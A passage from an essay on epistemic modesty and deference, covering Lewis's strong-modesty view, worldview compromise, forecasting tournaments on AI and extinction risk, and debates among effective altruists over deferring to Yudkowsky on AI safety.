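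This is the best point in the essay. Yudkowsky's account of bad incentives can explain how a whole profession stays wrong for years, but it doesn't show that a particular outsider is right, and Lewis was asking for a reason to think so. The same LessWrong reader had a partial answer, which was that dissenters look for the questions on which the majority is most likely to be mistaken, so they should do better than the general record of amateurs against experts would suggest. Cranks also look for such questions, so how much better dissenters do depends on how well they search.

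Lewis proposes a different test for people with new evidence. Their credence should be their forecast of what experts would think if they saw the evidence, discounted because people overrate their own discoveries. They should then show the experts the evidence. He also passes on the idea that a dissenter and a skeptic could hire an expert to read the dissenter's case, with the fee paid by whoever wrongly predicted the expert's reaction. Beckstead had already proposed much the same test, and both versions have the drawback that impressive people may not want to read the evidence.

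### The objections

Few epistemologists accept anything like strong modesty, and Lewis admits that most of his intelligent friends don't either, so by his own rule he should give it up.

Lewis replies that the philosophers who reject strong modesty may only mean that you are within your rights to stand firm, not that standing firm will make you more accurate. He also argues that many theories have problems when applied to themselves, including milder forms of modesty and, in his view, Bayesian accounts of belief. The theories that avoid the problem, such as ignoring peers altogether, are the least plausible. If you think trash collection is on Thursday but all your neighbors have put their trash out on Tuesday, you should at least wonder whether you have the wrong day. So Lewis keeps the rule but doesn't apply it to modesty itself.

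A rule can be accurate even if the experts on rules reject it, so the objection doesn't show that strong modesty is false. But exempting strong modesty from its own rule makes it harder to defend. Lewis has thought hard about modesty, found himself in the minority, and kept his view because the arguments seem good to him, and a dissenting macroeconomist could give the same reason for rejecting the consensus in macroeconomics.

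### Choosing the experts

Choosing whom to defer to also takes judgment. If you had asked in the early 1940s whether anyone would soon build a bomb vastly more powerful than existing ones, most explosives experts would have said no, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes.

Lewis accepts that you need some judgment of your own to get started, which you can revise later. In a case like this, he would ask whether the two groups had talked, and if so, which had changed its mind. Failing that, he would look for a third party who had heard both. The American and German governments had heard both groups, and each acted as if the physicists might be right. A LessWrong commenter objected that no ordinary person could have found this out at the time without getting shot.

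Lewis also suggests using your own judgment to decide which questions matter, then deferring on the answer to each. For example, astronomers once dismissed space travel, though they agreed with early rocket scientists about how much acceleration it would take. The two groups disagreed about whether anyone could produce that acceleration, and the rocket scientists were the experts on that question. The suggestion is sensible, but following it requires much of the reasoning that strong modesty was supposed to replace.

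A later critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued this point with an example about sleeping pills. Suppose you have picked Geoff and Hilda as equally good judges of whether the pills work, and Geoff then gives a homeopathic argument about them. If he had argued that way about another medicine, Lewis's view would have let you trust him less from the start. But on the critic's reading, you may not trust him less for what he says about the pills, because you must choose your experts before looking at their reasoning on the question at hand. The critic saw no good reason for this difference, and there doesn't seem to be one, since a homeopathic argument is evidence about Geoff's judgment whichever medicine it concerns.

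Without the restriction, though, a protectionist can discount every trade economist because he thinks they are wrong about trade. The critic replied that the fault lies in the protectionist's bad reasoning, not in allowing him to reason. That is true, but the protectionist can't tell that his reasoning is bad.

### Contrarians and discoverers

Experts have often ridiculed people who turned out to be right, and a modest person would have joined in. Lewis answers that far more mavericks turned out to be wrong. Modest people may also have been slower to recognize the horror of slavery, but he thinks they are less likely to be swept up in mistaken enthusiasms. He takes these to be more common than moral breakthroughs, though he counts neither.

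A better objection is that some people can tell when to dissent. Lewis looked at people with a reputation for this and found at best what he called an "epistemic venture capitalist," someone whose bold guesses come true more often than chance but less than half the time. He gives no figures for this and names nobody. He argues that when such a person attacks a consensus, others should lose some confidence in it without switching sides, and that the contrarians should think the same way about their own ideas. Venture capitalists make money even though most of their investments fail, which suggests that a view can be worth acting on even if it is probably false, but Lewis doesn't pursue this point.

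Lewis recommends that people keep both an independent impression and an all-things-considered view, because nobody would discover anything if everyone simply deferred. They can develop their own theories, argue for them in public and spend years on them while believing that they are probably wrong, because a community of people doing this will sometimes find a better answer. His model is Scott Sumner, the economist whose criticism of the Bank of Japan Yudkowsky had adopted and used as his favorite example of justified dissent. Lewis presents Sumner as fairly modest, because Sumner wrote that economists like him should look for the truth independently of the consensus, but that if someone made him dictator, he should implement the consensus policy and not his own.

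Lewis concedes that few people may be able to live like this. Some great discoverers were probably overconfident, and perhaps had to be. He would accept their overconfidence for the sake of discovery and leave calmer people to weigh what they find. One commenter objected, more practically, that someone who announces one belief and acts on another will look either insincere or incompetent.

### Shulman's challenge

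Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Lewis thanks for several of the hardest counterexamples, pressed him to give numerical credences for difficult cases. Shulman suspected that either strong modesty would give absurd credences or Lewis was not actually using it. In response, Lewis published his credences for five cases.

| Claim | Lewis's credence | His main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| God exists | 0.1 | Intelligent, informed people are mostly atheists, but some excellent thinkers are religious |
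| People have libertarian free will, meaning choices that prior causes don't fix | 0.1 | A sizable minority of philosophers and other intelligent people think so |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.005 | Christianity is a small part of the range of possible theisms, and historians and similar experts weigh against it |
| Someone has achieved cold fusion | 0.00001 | Scientists overwhelmingly reject it, and its supporters look much less reliable |
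| Extrasensory perception is real | 0.000001 | Scientists almost all reject it, and its researchers have a bad record of prediction |

Yudkowsky had argued that since most people believe in God, a modest person should too. Lewis mostly discounts the majority because believers did not reach their view independently. He also discounts philosophers of religion, who are mostly theists, because believers are more likely to go into the field. This answers the crude version of the argument but not Yudkowsky's point about priests, because a believer could likewise discount atheist scientists for absorbing their atheism from colleagues. Lewis admits in a footnote that adjustments like these leave plenty of room to get whatever answer you wanted.

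Two of the other figures look even less like deference. Lewis uses his own reasoning about probability, rather than anyone's opinion, to conclude that Christianity is a small part of all possible theisms, and many of the religious thinkers who keep his credence in God as high as 0.1 are presumably Christians. On extrasensory perception, he grants that a small fraction of reasonable people believe in it. If one in a thousand of the people he counts were 90% sure of it and the rest gave it no chance, the straight average would be 0.0009, which is 900 times his figure of one in a million. He must be using some other formula or giving the believers almost no weight. His numbers are reasonable, but Shulman seems to have been right about how he got them.

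Shulman also suggested that a 10% chance that God exists should change what Lewis does, for example by leading him to fund theology in the hope of an infinite reward. Lewis replied that virtually no theists recommend this.

### Compromising on plans

The AI researcher Richard Ngo at first held views close to Lewis's. His blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017) began from the case of meeting someone exactly as intelligent, rational and well informed as you. He noticed only after finishing it that Lewis had made very similar points a few days earlier. By 2022 he had decided that it was often a mistake to merge people's credences at all.

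Ngo was thinking of disagreements between whole worldviews, such as ideologies, scientific paradigms or a friend's general outlook. Suppose one worldview implies that you will probably get into MIT but regret going, and another that you have almost no chance but would love it there. If you average the chances and the outcomes separately, you get a fair chance of a fairly good result. This makes applying look more promising than it does under either worldview, since both imply that it isn't worth much effort.

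Ngo proposed working out what each worldview recommends and then compromising among the recommendations. You estimate how useful each worldview's advice is, identify the decisions that matter most according to each, and give that worldview more influence over them. He compared this to a parliament in which each worldview's delegate has votes in proportion to how much you trust that worldview. If two worldviews disagree about how to spend a budget, you can spend half the money on each one's top priority.

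Ngo distinguished useful advice from accurate prediction. The rule "don't believe extreme claims" will nearly always be right, but following it could make you miss the one extreme opportunity that mattered. An overconfident friend may still rank your options correctly. Ngo also thought you should usually give your own worldview extra weight, because you understand it well enough to apply it consistently but will only half understand other people's.

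He granted that some choices allow no compromise, and that you rarely find out how good a piece of advice was, since you follow only one plan. His method suits a funder, who can divide money, better than a forecaster, who has to give a single number. It also doesn't answer Lewis's question. Understanding your own worldview is a reason to expect that you will apply it well, but it doesn't show that the worldview is good, since people with bad worldviews understand theirs too.

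In 2023, a commenter on a post by Philip Trammell, then an economics PhD student at Oxford, made a similar complaint about credences. In the commenter's example, you think a plan has a 90% chance of earning $1,000, experts think it has a 10% chance of earning $100, and you trust yourself and the experts equally. Averaging the chances gives 50% and averaging the payoffs gives $550, so the plan seems to be worth $275. But the plan is worth $900 on your view and $10 on theirs, which averages to $455. The commenter concluded that all-things-considered credences are the wrong thing to act on.

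The arithmetic is right but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the $275 comes from treating the chance of success and the size of the payoff as unrelated. If the plan works, that is evidence that you were right about it. Before you try it, there is a 45% chance that you are right and it works, and a 5% chance that the experts are right and it works anyway. Given success, then, the odds are nine to one that you were right, and the expected payoff is

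0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910

The overall chance of success is still 50%, and half of $910 is $455, so ordinary credences give the same answer as averaging the two expected values. The same correction resolves the MIT case.

Trammell made this reply with a different example. You see the corner of something sticking out of the ground, which may be a treasure chest or a boulder, and you are more likely to succeed in digging it up if it's the chest. The expected value of digging is the probability that it's treasure, times the probability that you can dig it up if it is, times what the treasure is worth. Both probabilities can be all-things-considered ones.

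The commenter did usefully warn that people who adopt the experts' odds on whether a plan will work also need to ask what the plan would be worth if the experts turn out to be wrong. Being right against a consensus is often very valuable, but not always. Another commenter pointed out that a method of landing a plane that 99% of pilots reject doesn't become ten times more valuable if 99.9% of them reject it.

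### When to trust your own side

In his post, Trammell asked whether effective altruists should defer to each other more than to anyone else. He had long assumed they should not. In his research he took ordinary people's beliefs as given and asked what would follow if only the goal changed, from what people usually want to doing the most good. But effective altruists seemed to have recognized the importance of Covid and of progress in AI early, and he wanted a principled way to allow for that without creating an echo chamber.

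Outsiders' disagreement can be evidence against a view even if they haven't studied the arguments, though people often dismiss it for that reason. They do this, for example, with Mark Zuckerberg, who thinks a catastrophe from AI is much less likely than Yudkowsky does. Aumann's theorem doesn't require Zuckerberg to have studied the arguments, since he could have moved toward Yudkowsky's view on learning what it was. The fact that he hasn't is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view. Sikh scholars know the arguments about Sikhism best, but they too should learn something from how few outsiders found it plausible enough to look into.

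Insiders do know how their community came to its views. Trammell proposed using this knowledge to pick sides in a way that even a very modest person could accept. Under this proposal, members should move toward their community's views if it began with ordinary beliefs and research led it to unusual ones, but toward everyone else's views if its beliefs were unusual from the start.

He illustrated this with a small model. Half of a population are skeptics, who start with a credence of 1/3 in some claim, and half are enthusiasts, who start at 1/2. Everyone knows that one member has done some research, which had a 10% chance of raising her credence by 1/6, a 10% chance of lowering it by 1/6, and an 80% chance of turning up nothing. She announces that her credence is now 1/2. She may be a skeptic who found supporting evidence or an enthusiast who found nothing, and the second is eight times as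 likely. Someone who doesn't know which group she started in should therefore give only a 1/9 chance that she found evidence, and raise their own credence by only 1/9 of 1/6. This takes a skeptic from 0.33 to 0.35.

A friend who knows that Anna used to be a skeptic can tell that she found something, and should raise his estimate by the full 1/6, to 1/2 if he was a skeptic and 2/3 if he was an enthusiast. Even if he doesn't know which starting point was more reasonable, he can be confident that 1/2 isn't too high. If he knows that she was always an enthusiast, he shouldn't change his estimate.

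In effective altruism's case, Trammell would give the community's views on explosive economic growth from AI significantly more weight than outsiders' views, because many people had started with typical expectations and changed them after a lot of research. He would give its views on the risk that AI will destroy humanity only slightly more weight, because many members had worried about it before much research existed, and newcomers who found the idea crazy tended to leave. He would give its views on polyamory less weight than other people's, because he thought the community attracted people who were open to such things and that it had not studied the question especially hard.

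The history is hard to interpret. A commenter asked whether the philosopher Toby Ord was worried in 2009 about threats to human survival because he had unusual instincts or because he knew arguments that few others did. The commenter also suspected that people who spend years in a community nearly always come to think it is better informed than it looks from outside, though they rarely spend as long in any other. Trammell agreed with these worries but saw them as problems with applying the rule, not with the rule itself.

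He also raised a doubt about his own best example. Investors could make a great deal of money by knowing that explosive growth was coming, and the research on it was long but public. If effective altruists knew more, somebody at Goldman Sachs should have found it worthwhile to read the reports.

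## Deference inside effective altruism and its effect on AI safety, 2017 to 2026

Lewis also complained in his essay that the rationalists and effective altruists he was writing for were too quick to dismiss outside experts, yet deferred heavily to a few prominent people on their own side. If he was right, their deference was inconsistent, because someone who distrusts economists on the grounds that they may all share the same mistake should worry at least as much about a small circle of people who read the same blogs. Members of these communities have since argued about whether the complaint is fair, and later about whether this deference has harmed their work on AI risk.

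### How much do members defer?

In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie (2022) wrote that he often met deeply involved effective altruists who had taken their choice of cause or career from others without looking into it. Savoie, who co-founded an organization that starts new charities, proposed that people should defer less as they gain experience. He compared two donors. John has read one book on effective altruism and gives a tenth of his income to charities recommended by GiveWell, a full-time charity evaluator. Sally has worked in the movement for years and spends dozens of hours looking into opportunities that most members haven't heard of, but still gives her money to the movement's main funds because their grantmakers have more experience. Savoie thought John had decided well, but that Sally had wasted what she knew.

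He also warned that people adopt others' value judgments without noticing. GiveWell knows far more than a donor about how many lives a malaria charity saves, but it has no such advantage in deciding how much extra income is worth as much as a life.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, doubted that effective altruists defer more than other people. They seemed to him more likely to say when they were deferring than the graduate and law students he had known, who just said "I think X." Another commenter replied that deference in the movement was still high by the standards it claims to follow. Kokotajlo agreed, and said that more members should defer less, especially about AI timelines (forecasts of when AI will match or exceed humans at most work).

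Stefan Schubert, a researcher who has written about effective altruism, thought many effective altruists defer too little. People naturally give their own beliefs too much weight, and he doubted that they had fully corrected for this. He often saw newcomers criticize a long-standing practice without asking whether others had thought about it for longer.

Savoie answered that experienced people had advised against starting both his own organization and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then one of the movement's biggest donors. He meant both as successes that deference would have prevented. Five months later FTX collapsed, and its founder turned out to have been defrauding customers. The example now supports the experienced people, though Savoie didn't give their reasons.

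All of this is testimony, and people who know different members will have different impressions. Sam Clarke tried to measure deference on one topic. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports his October 2022 survey, in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong ranked the three people they deferred to most. Respondents could name themselves, and they named themselves and Ajeya Cotra at least twice as often as anyone else. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and had written a long report on timelines. Next came Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy.

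There were fewer separate opinions than names. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions. He also suspected that some of the people named less often were deferring to those named more often.

Anyone could answer the survey, so the respondents probably weren't typical of the community. They also had to decide for themselves how much they needed to have read for a view to count as their own, and Clarke thought some might have named themselves because having your own view is "cool." The survey can't show how much community members relied on other people's opinions, but it does suggest that Yudkowsky was not the person they relied on most, at least for timelines.

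### Yudkowsky's record

Yudkowsky's influence was clearer on the question of how dangerous AI is. In an essay published in the spring of 2022, he said that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. The essay contained few new arguments but alarmed many readers, and Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, took this as a sign of deference. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

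Garfinkel's evidence was a list of Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the planet "no later than 2010." In 2001 he expected his small institute to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, he described a small team of programmers who find some deep insights and write an AI in a basement that can improve its own code. The AI would need little computing power, and he thought it could soon multiply the world's economic output many times. Hanson put more weight on computing power and on accumulated content, roughly what people now call data.

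Garfinkel said he had cherry-picked the list, and that a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky often drew attention to his own successes. He also admitted he hadn't properly read some of the early technical work he was criticizing.

By late 2026 the first two forecasts have failed. The 2008 forecast was wrong about how AI would reach its present abilities. Large companies developed them using enormous amounts of data and computing power, and AI began changing the economy without a program in a basement first taking over the world. Hanson was closer on this, although he had also praised Cyc, a failed attempt to build AI from hand-written facts. Progress could still speed up abruptly once AI does most AI research. These failures also aren't direct evidence about whether a very capable AI would be dangerous.

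Richard Ngo, whose own views on modesty had changed by then, thought Garfinkel was judging Yudkowsky by the wrong standard. Ngo wrote that most people in the field have no embarrassing forecasts because they never made big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry." He thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, not for settling exact probabilities. He also thought effective altruism had moved strongly toward Yudkowsky's ideas over the previous decade. Garfinkel replied that the community already took AI risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was 5% or 99%.

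The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave an example of why that matters. Suppose AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, a figure he had heard attributed to Yudkowsky. Work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic then helps in only one case in 10,000, because in all the others AI kills everyone anyway. If the chance is 50%, the same work helps in half of all cases, so it is worth 5,000 times as much.

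Ngo thought such calculations exaggerated the difference. Suppose a project is valuable only if certain claims of Yudkowsky's are true. Yudkowsky gives them 90% and everyone else gives them 10%. You cut his figure to 45% to allow for overconfidence and give him 30% of the weight:

0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The project then looks about twice as valuable as it would if you had ignored him, and a factor of two rarely changes a grant decision in such an uncertain field. Shah objected that people also disagree about how much good a project would do if the claims are true, and those estimates can differ by factors of thousands. Ngo's considered answer was to compromise between the plans of different worldviews rather than between their probabilities. Shah pointed out that even then, cutting a worldview's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of the budget.

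Shah was right that people making decisions now need to know roughly how far to trust Yudkowsky's numbers. But Ngo noticed a flaw in judging people by their records. Someone who states an independent impression in public will look more overconfident than someone who reports an all-things-considered view. If you defer to whoever looks better calibrated, you may be deferring to people who are themselves deferring to others.

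Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it properly, since he had never weighed the bad forecasts against Yudkowsky's long experience. He had started with an impression and listed the examples that came to mind. He also considered removing one, about Yudkowsky's use of theorems on rational choice, after Shah and another commenter suggested a more charitable reading. He still believed that the record showed a bias toward dramatic, overconfident predictions. He added that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of how likely it is, since overconfidence can lead someone to take an idea seriously before others do.

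### Experts and superforecasters

A forecasting tournament on these questions, held the same year, gives better evidence than a list of one man's mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute (2023) reported the results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. From June to October 2022, superforecasters with strong records on short-term questions and specialists in various threats to humanity made predictions, explained them and tried to persuade each other, with money at stake. The median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. The two groups differed most about AI.

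Few participants changed their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) noted that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing the evidence. They suggested that participants had instead looked for evidence that supported their existing views, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

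Some participants gave more ordinary reasons for failing to persuade each other, such as the slow comment threads they had to argue in. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore weaker evidence that people can't persuade each other than the length of the discussion suggests.

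The Forecasting Research Institute also ran a smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Weighting the two groups equally produces about 10%, an estimate that almost nobody in either group would give.

In *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), the institute scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these asked how well AI would do on well-known tests, and each group had given these probabilities to what actually happened:

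| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters and the specialists both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Deferring to the superforecasters, who had the best general forecasting records, would therefore have led to worse forecasts about AI than deferring to the specialists. This is also a modest success for effective altruism, since about 42% of the specialists had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

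The significance of these results is easy to overstate. Language models improved faster than people expected, and that one surprise accounts for much of all four results, so they are far from four independent tests. Specialists also expected more progress than superforecasters did in clean hydrogen and carbon dioxide capture from the air, and on those questions the specialists were less accurate. Perhaps specialists expect technology in general to advance quickly, and AI happened to be the field where it did. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, as expected from the arithmetic of averaging.

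The forecasters who were most accurate on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as the others. Nobody can yet use these accuracy scores to decide whose forecasts of extinction from AI to believe.

Later evidence on the pace of AI supports the same conclusion as the tournament. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. The heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, but he found that even his own forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 had been too slow.

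Superforecasters have since caught up with experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported a survey from April and May of that year. Respondents forecast when most of the survey's panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Experts and superforecasters both thought this about 80% likely before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts did. Since the summer of 2025, they had raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society about twice as much as the experts had. These weren't necessarily the same people as in the tournament, but watching AI improve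 seems to have changed more minds than the tournament's four months of argument did.

### Did deference distort work on AI safety?

The most direct claim that deference affected AI safety comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who used to work at the institute Yudkowsky founded. In 2016, if somebody asked why he was studying decision theory, he would explain how it could help people understand and control an AI's goals. He now wishes he had begun with "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that," and added that it seemed interesting and he knew math. In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen (2025) argued that many people had done the same, and that the field therefore put too much into technical research and too little into persuading society not to build AI that matches or exceeds humans.

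He described how someone adopts a view because people they respect hold it, feels that they ought to have reasons of their own, and so finds some. Listeners then hear what sounds like another independent judgment. Benson-Tilsen thought something similar had inflated the consensus that such an AI will arrive within ten years. He considered that consensus somewhat overconfident, and found it hard to argue with because nobody in particular seemed responsible for it.

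Wei Dai, who has written about decision theory on LessWrong since its early days, agreed that people had deferred too much to Yudkowsky but thought they could have avoided it. In Dai's view, Yudkowsky had made obvious strategic mistakes. Yudkowsky had set out to build a safe AI first without worrying enough that this would inspire others to race him, and he had thought a small team could win that race despite the extra work of making its AI safe. Dai had objected at the time, and he argued that anyone planning to spend a career on AI risk could have studied these questions before choosing whom to follow.

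Benson-Tilsen replied that each of the questions could take a career to master, and that newcomers have to start somewhere. He still thought Yudkowsky was the best strategist in the field, but that deferring to him had gone badly. Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to strategic questions but less good at choosing a strategy, and that people had mistaken the first skill for the second.

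Dai also blamed Yudkowsky for writing so confidently and not discouraging deference. But Garfinkel, hardly a partisan of Yudkowsky's, had said that Yudkowsky often warned against deferring too much and explained his views at length so that people could judge them.

Benson-Tilsen can speak reliably about his own reasons in 2016, but his claim about the whole field is much harder to check, because it depends on what everyone else would have done without Yudkowsky. Many people in the field were mathematicians and programmers, who might have chosen technical research anyway, and it would have been hard to interest the public in stopping a technology that barely worked. Nobody in this exchange offered figures on how money or careers would otherwise have been divided. One commenter thought that drawing young people into AI had been one of the main effects of Yudkowsky's work.

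The experts and superforecasters surveyed in 2026 gave median AI timelines of more than 20 years, so a presumption of less than ten looks unusual. But similar forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress for years, and a consensus that comes from only a few people's thinking can still be closer to the truth than a broader one.

Benson-Tilsen asked people to say when they were deferring and to whom, not to stop deferring. If someone said they believed in short timelines because Alice did, others could examine Alice's argument instead of a vague general opinion. This takes almost no effort to try and is close to what Finney and Lewis had recommended. It would also help to stop information cascades, since listeners would know not to count Alice's opinion twice.

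Labeling a belief as borrowed would not solve two of the problems Benson-Tilsen had listed in *Dangers of deference* (2022). He pointed out that someone who borrows a conclusion lacks the detailed reasoning behind it, so they can't tell how new evidence should change it. They also have less reason to look for evidence at all. In the discussion of Savoie's post, a commenter had also worried that a community that is open about deferring may look more reliable than others without being more accurate.

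Others think the community's deference has mostly served it well. *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* (2026), by a blogger who had recently joined the research organization Forethought, argued that effective altruists had been right early about AI and pandemics. The blogger used to wonder whether anyone had properly checked the movement's main ideas, but after getting to know leading figures such as the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, he became confident that they had. He was glad he didn't have to rank threats to humanity by himself.

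Being right early about AI is real evidence, and most people did dismiss the idea. But the author chose successes for the post much as Garfinkel chose failures, and only a list made in advance could show how often the movement is right. His impression of its leaders is also weak evidence, because he met them as a colleague who already shared many of their views. One commenter objected that he counted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a top moral priority, among the movement's successes. Longtermism is a value judgment, so counting it as a success assumes that it is correct.

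The same commenter complained about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours had made a popular video about the scenario and called it "research-based," which the commenter thought made a model built partly on invented numbers sound like research. Another commenter argued that rough numbers were better than none, and credited the forecasters with moving their dates back when they changed their minds. A third pointed out how uncertain the forecasters were. For both Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, the dates by which they gave superintelligence a 10% and a 90% chance of arriving were more than a hundred years apart. Anyone who came away from the video believing in 2027 was deferring to forecasters who were much less sure of that date.
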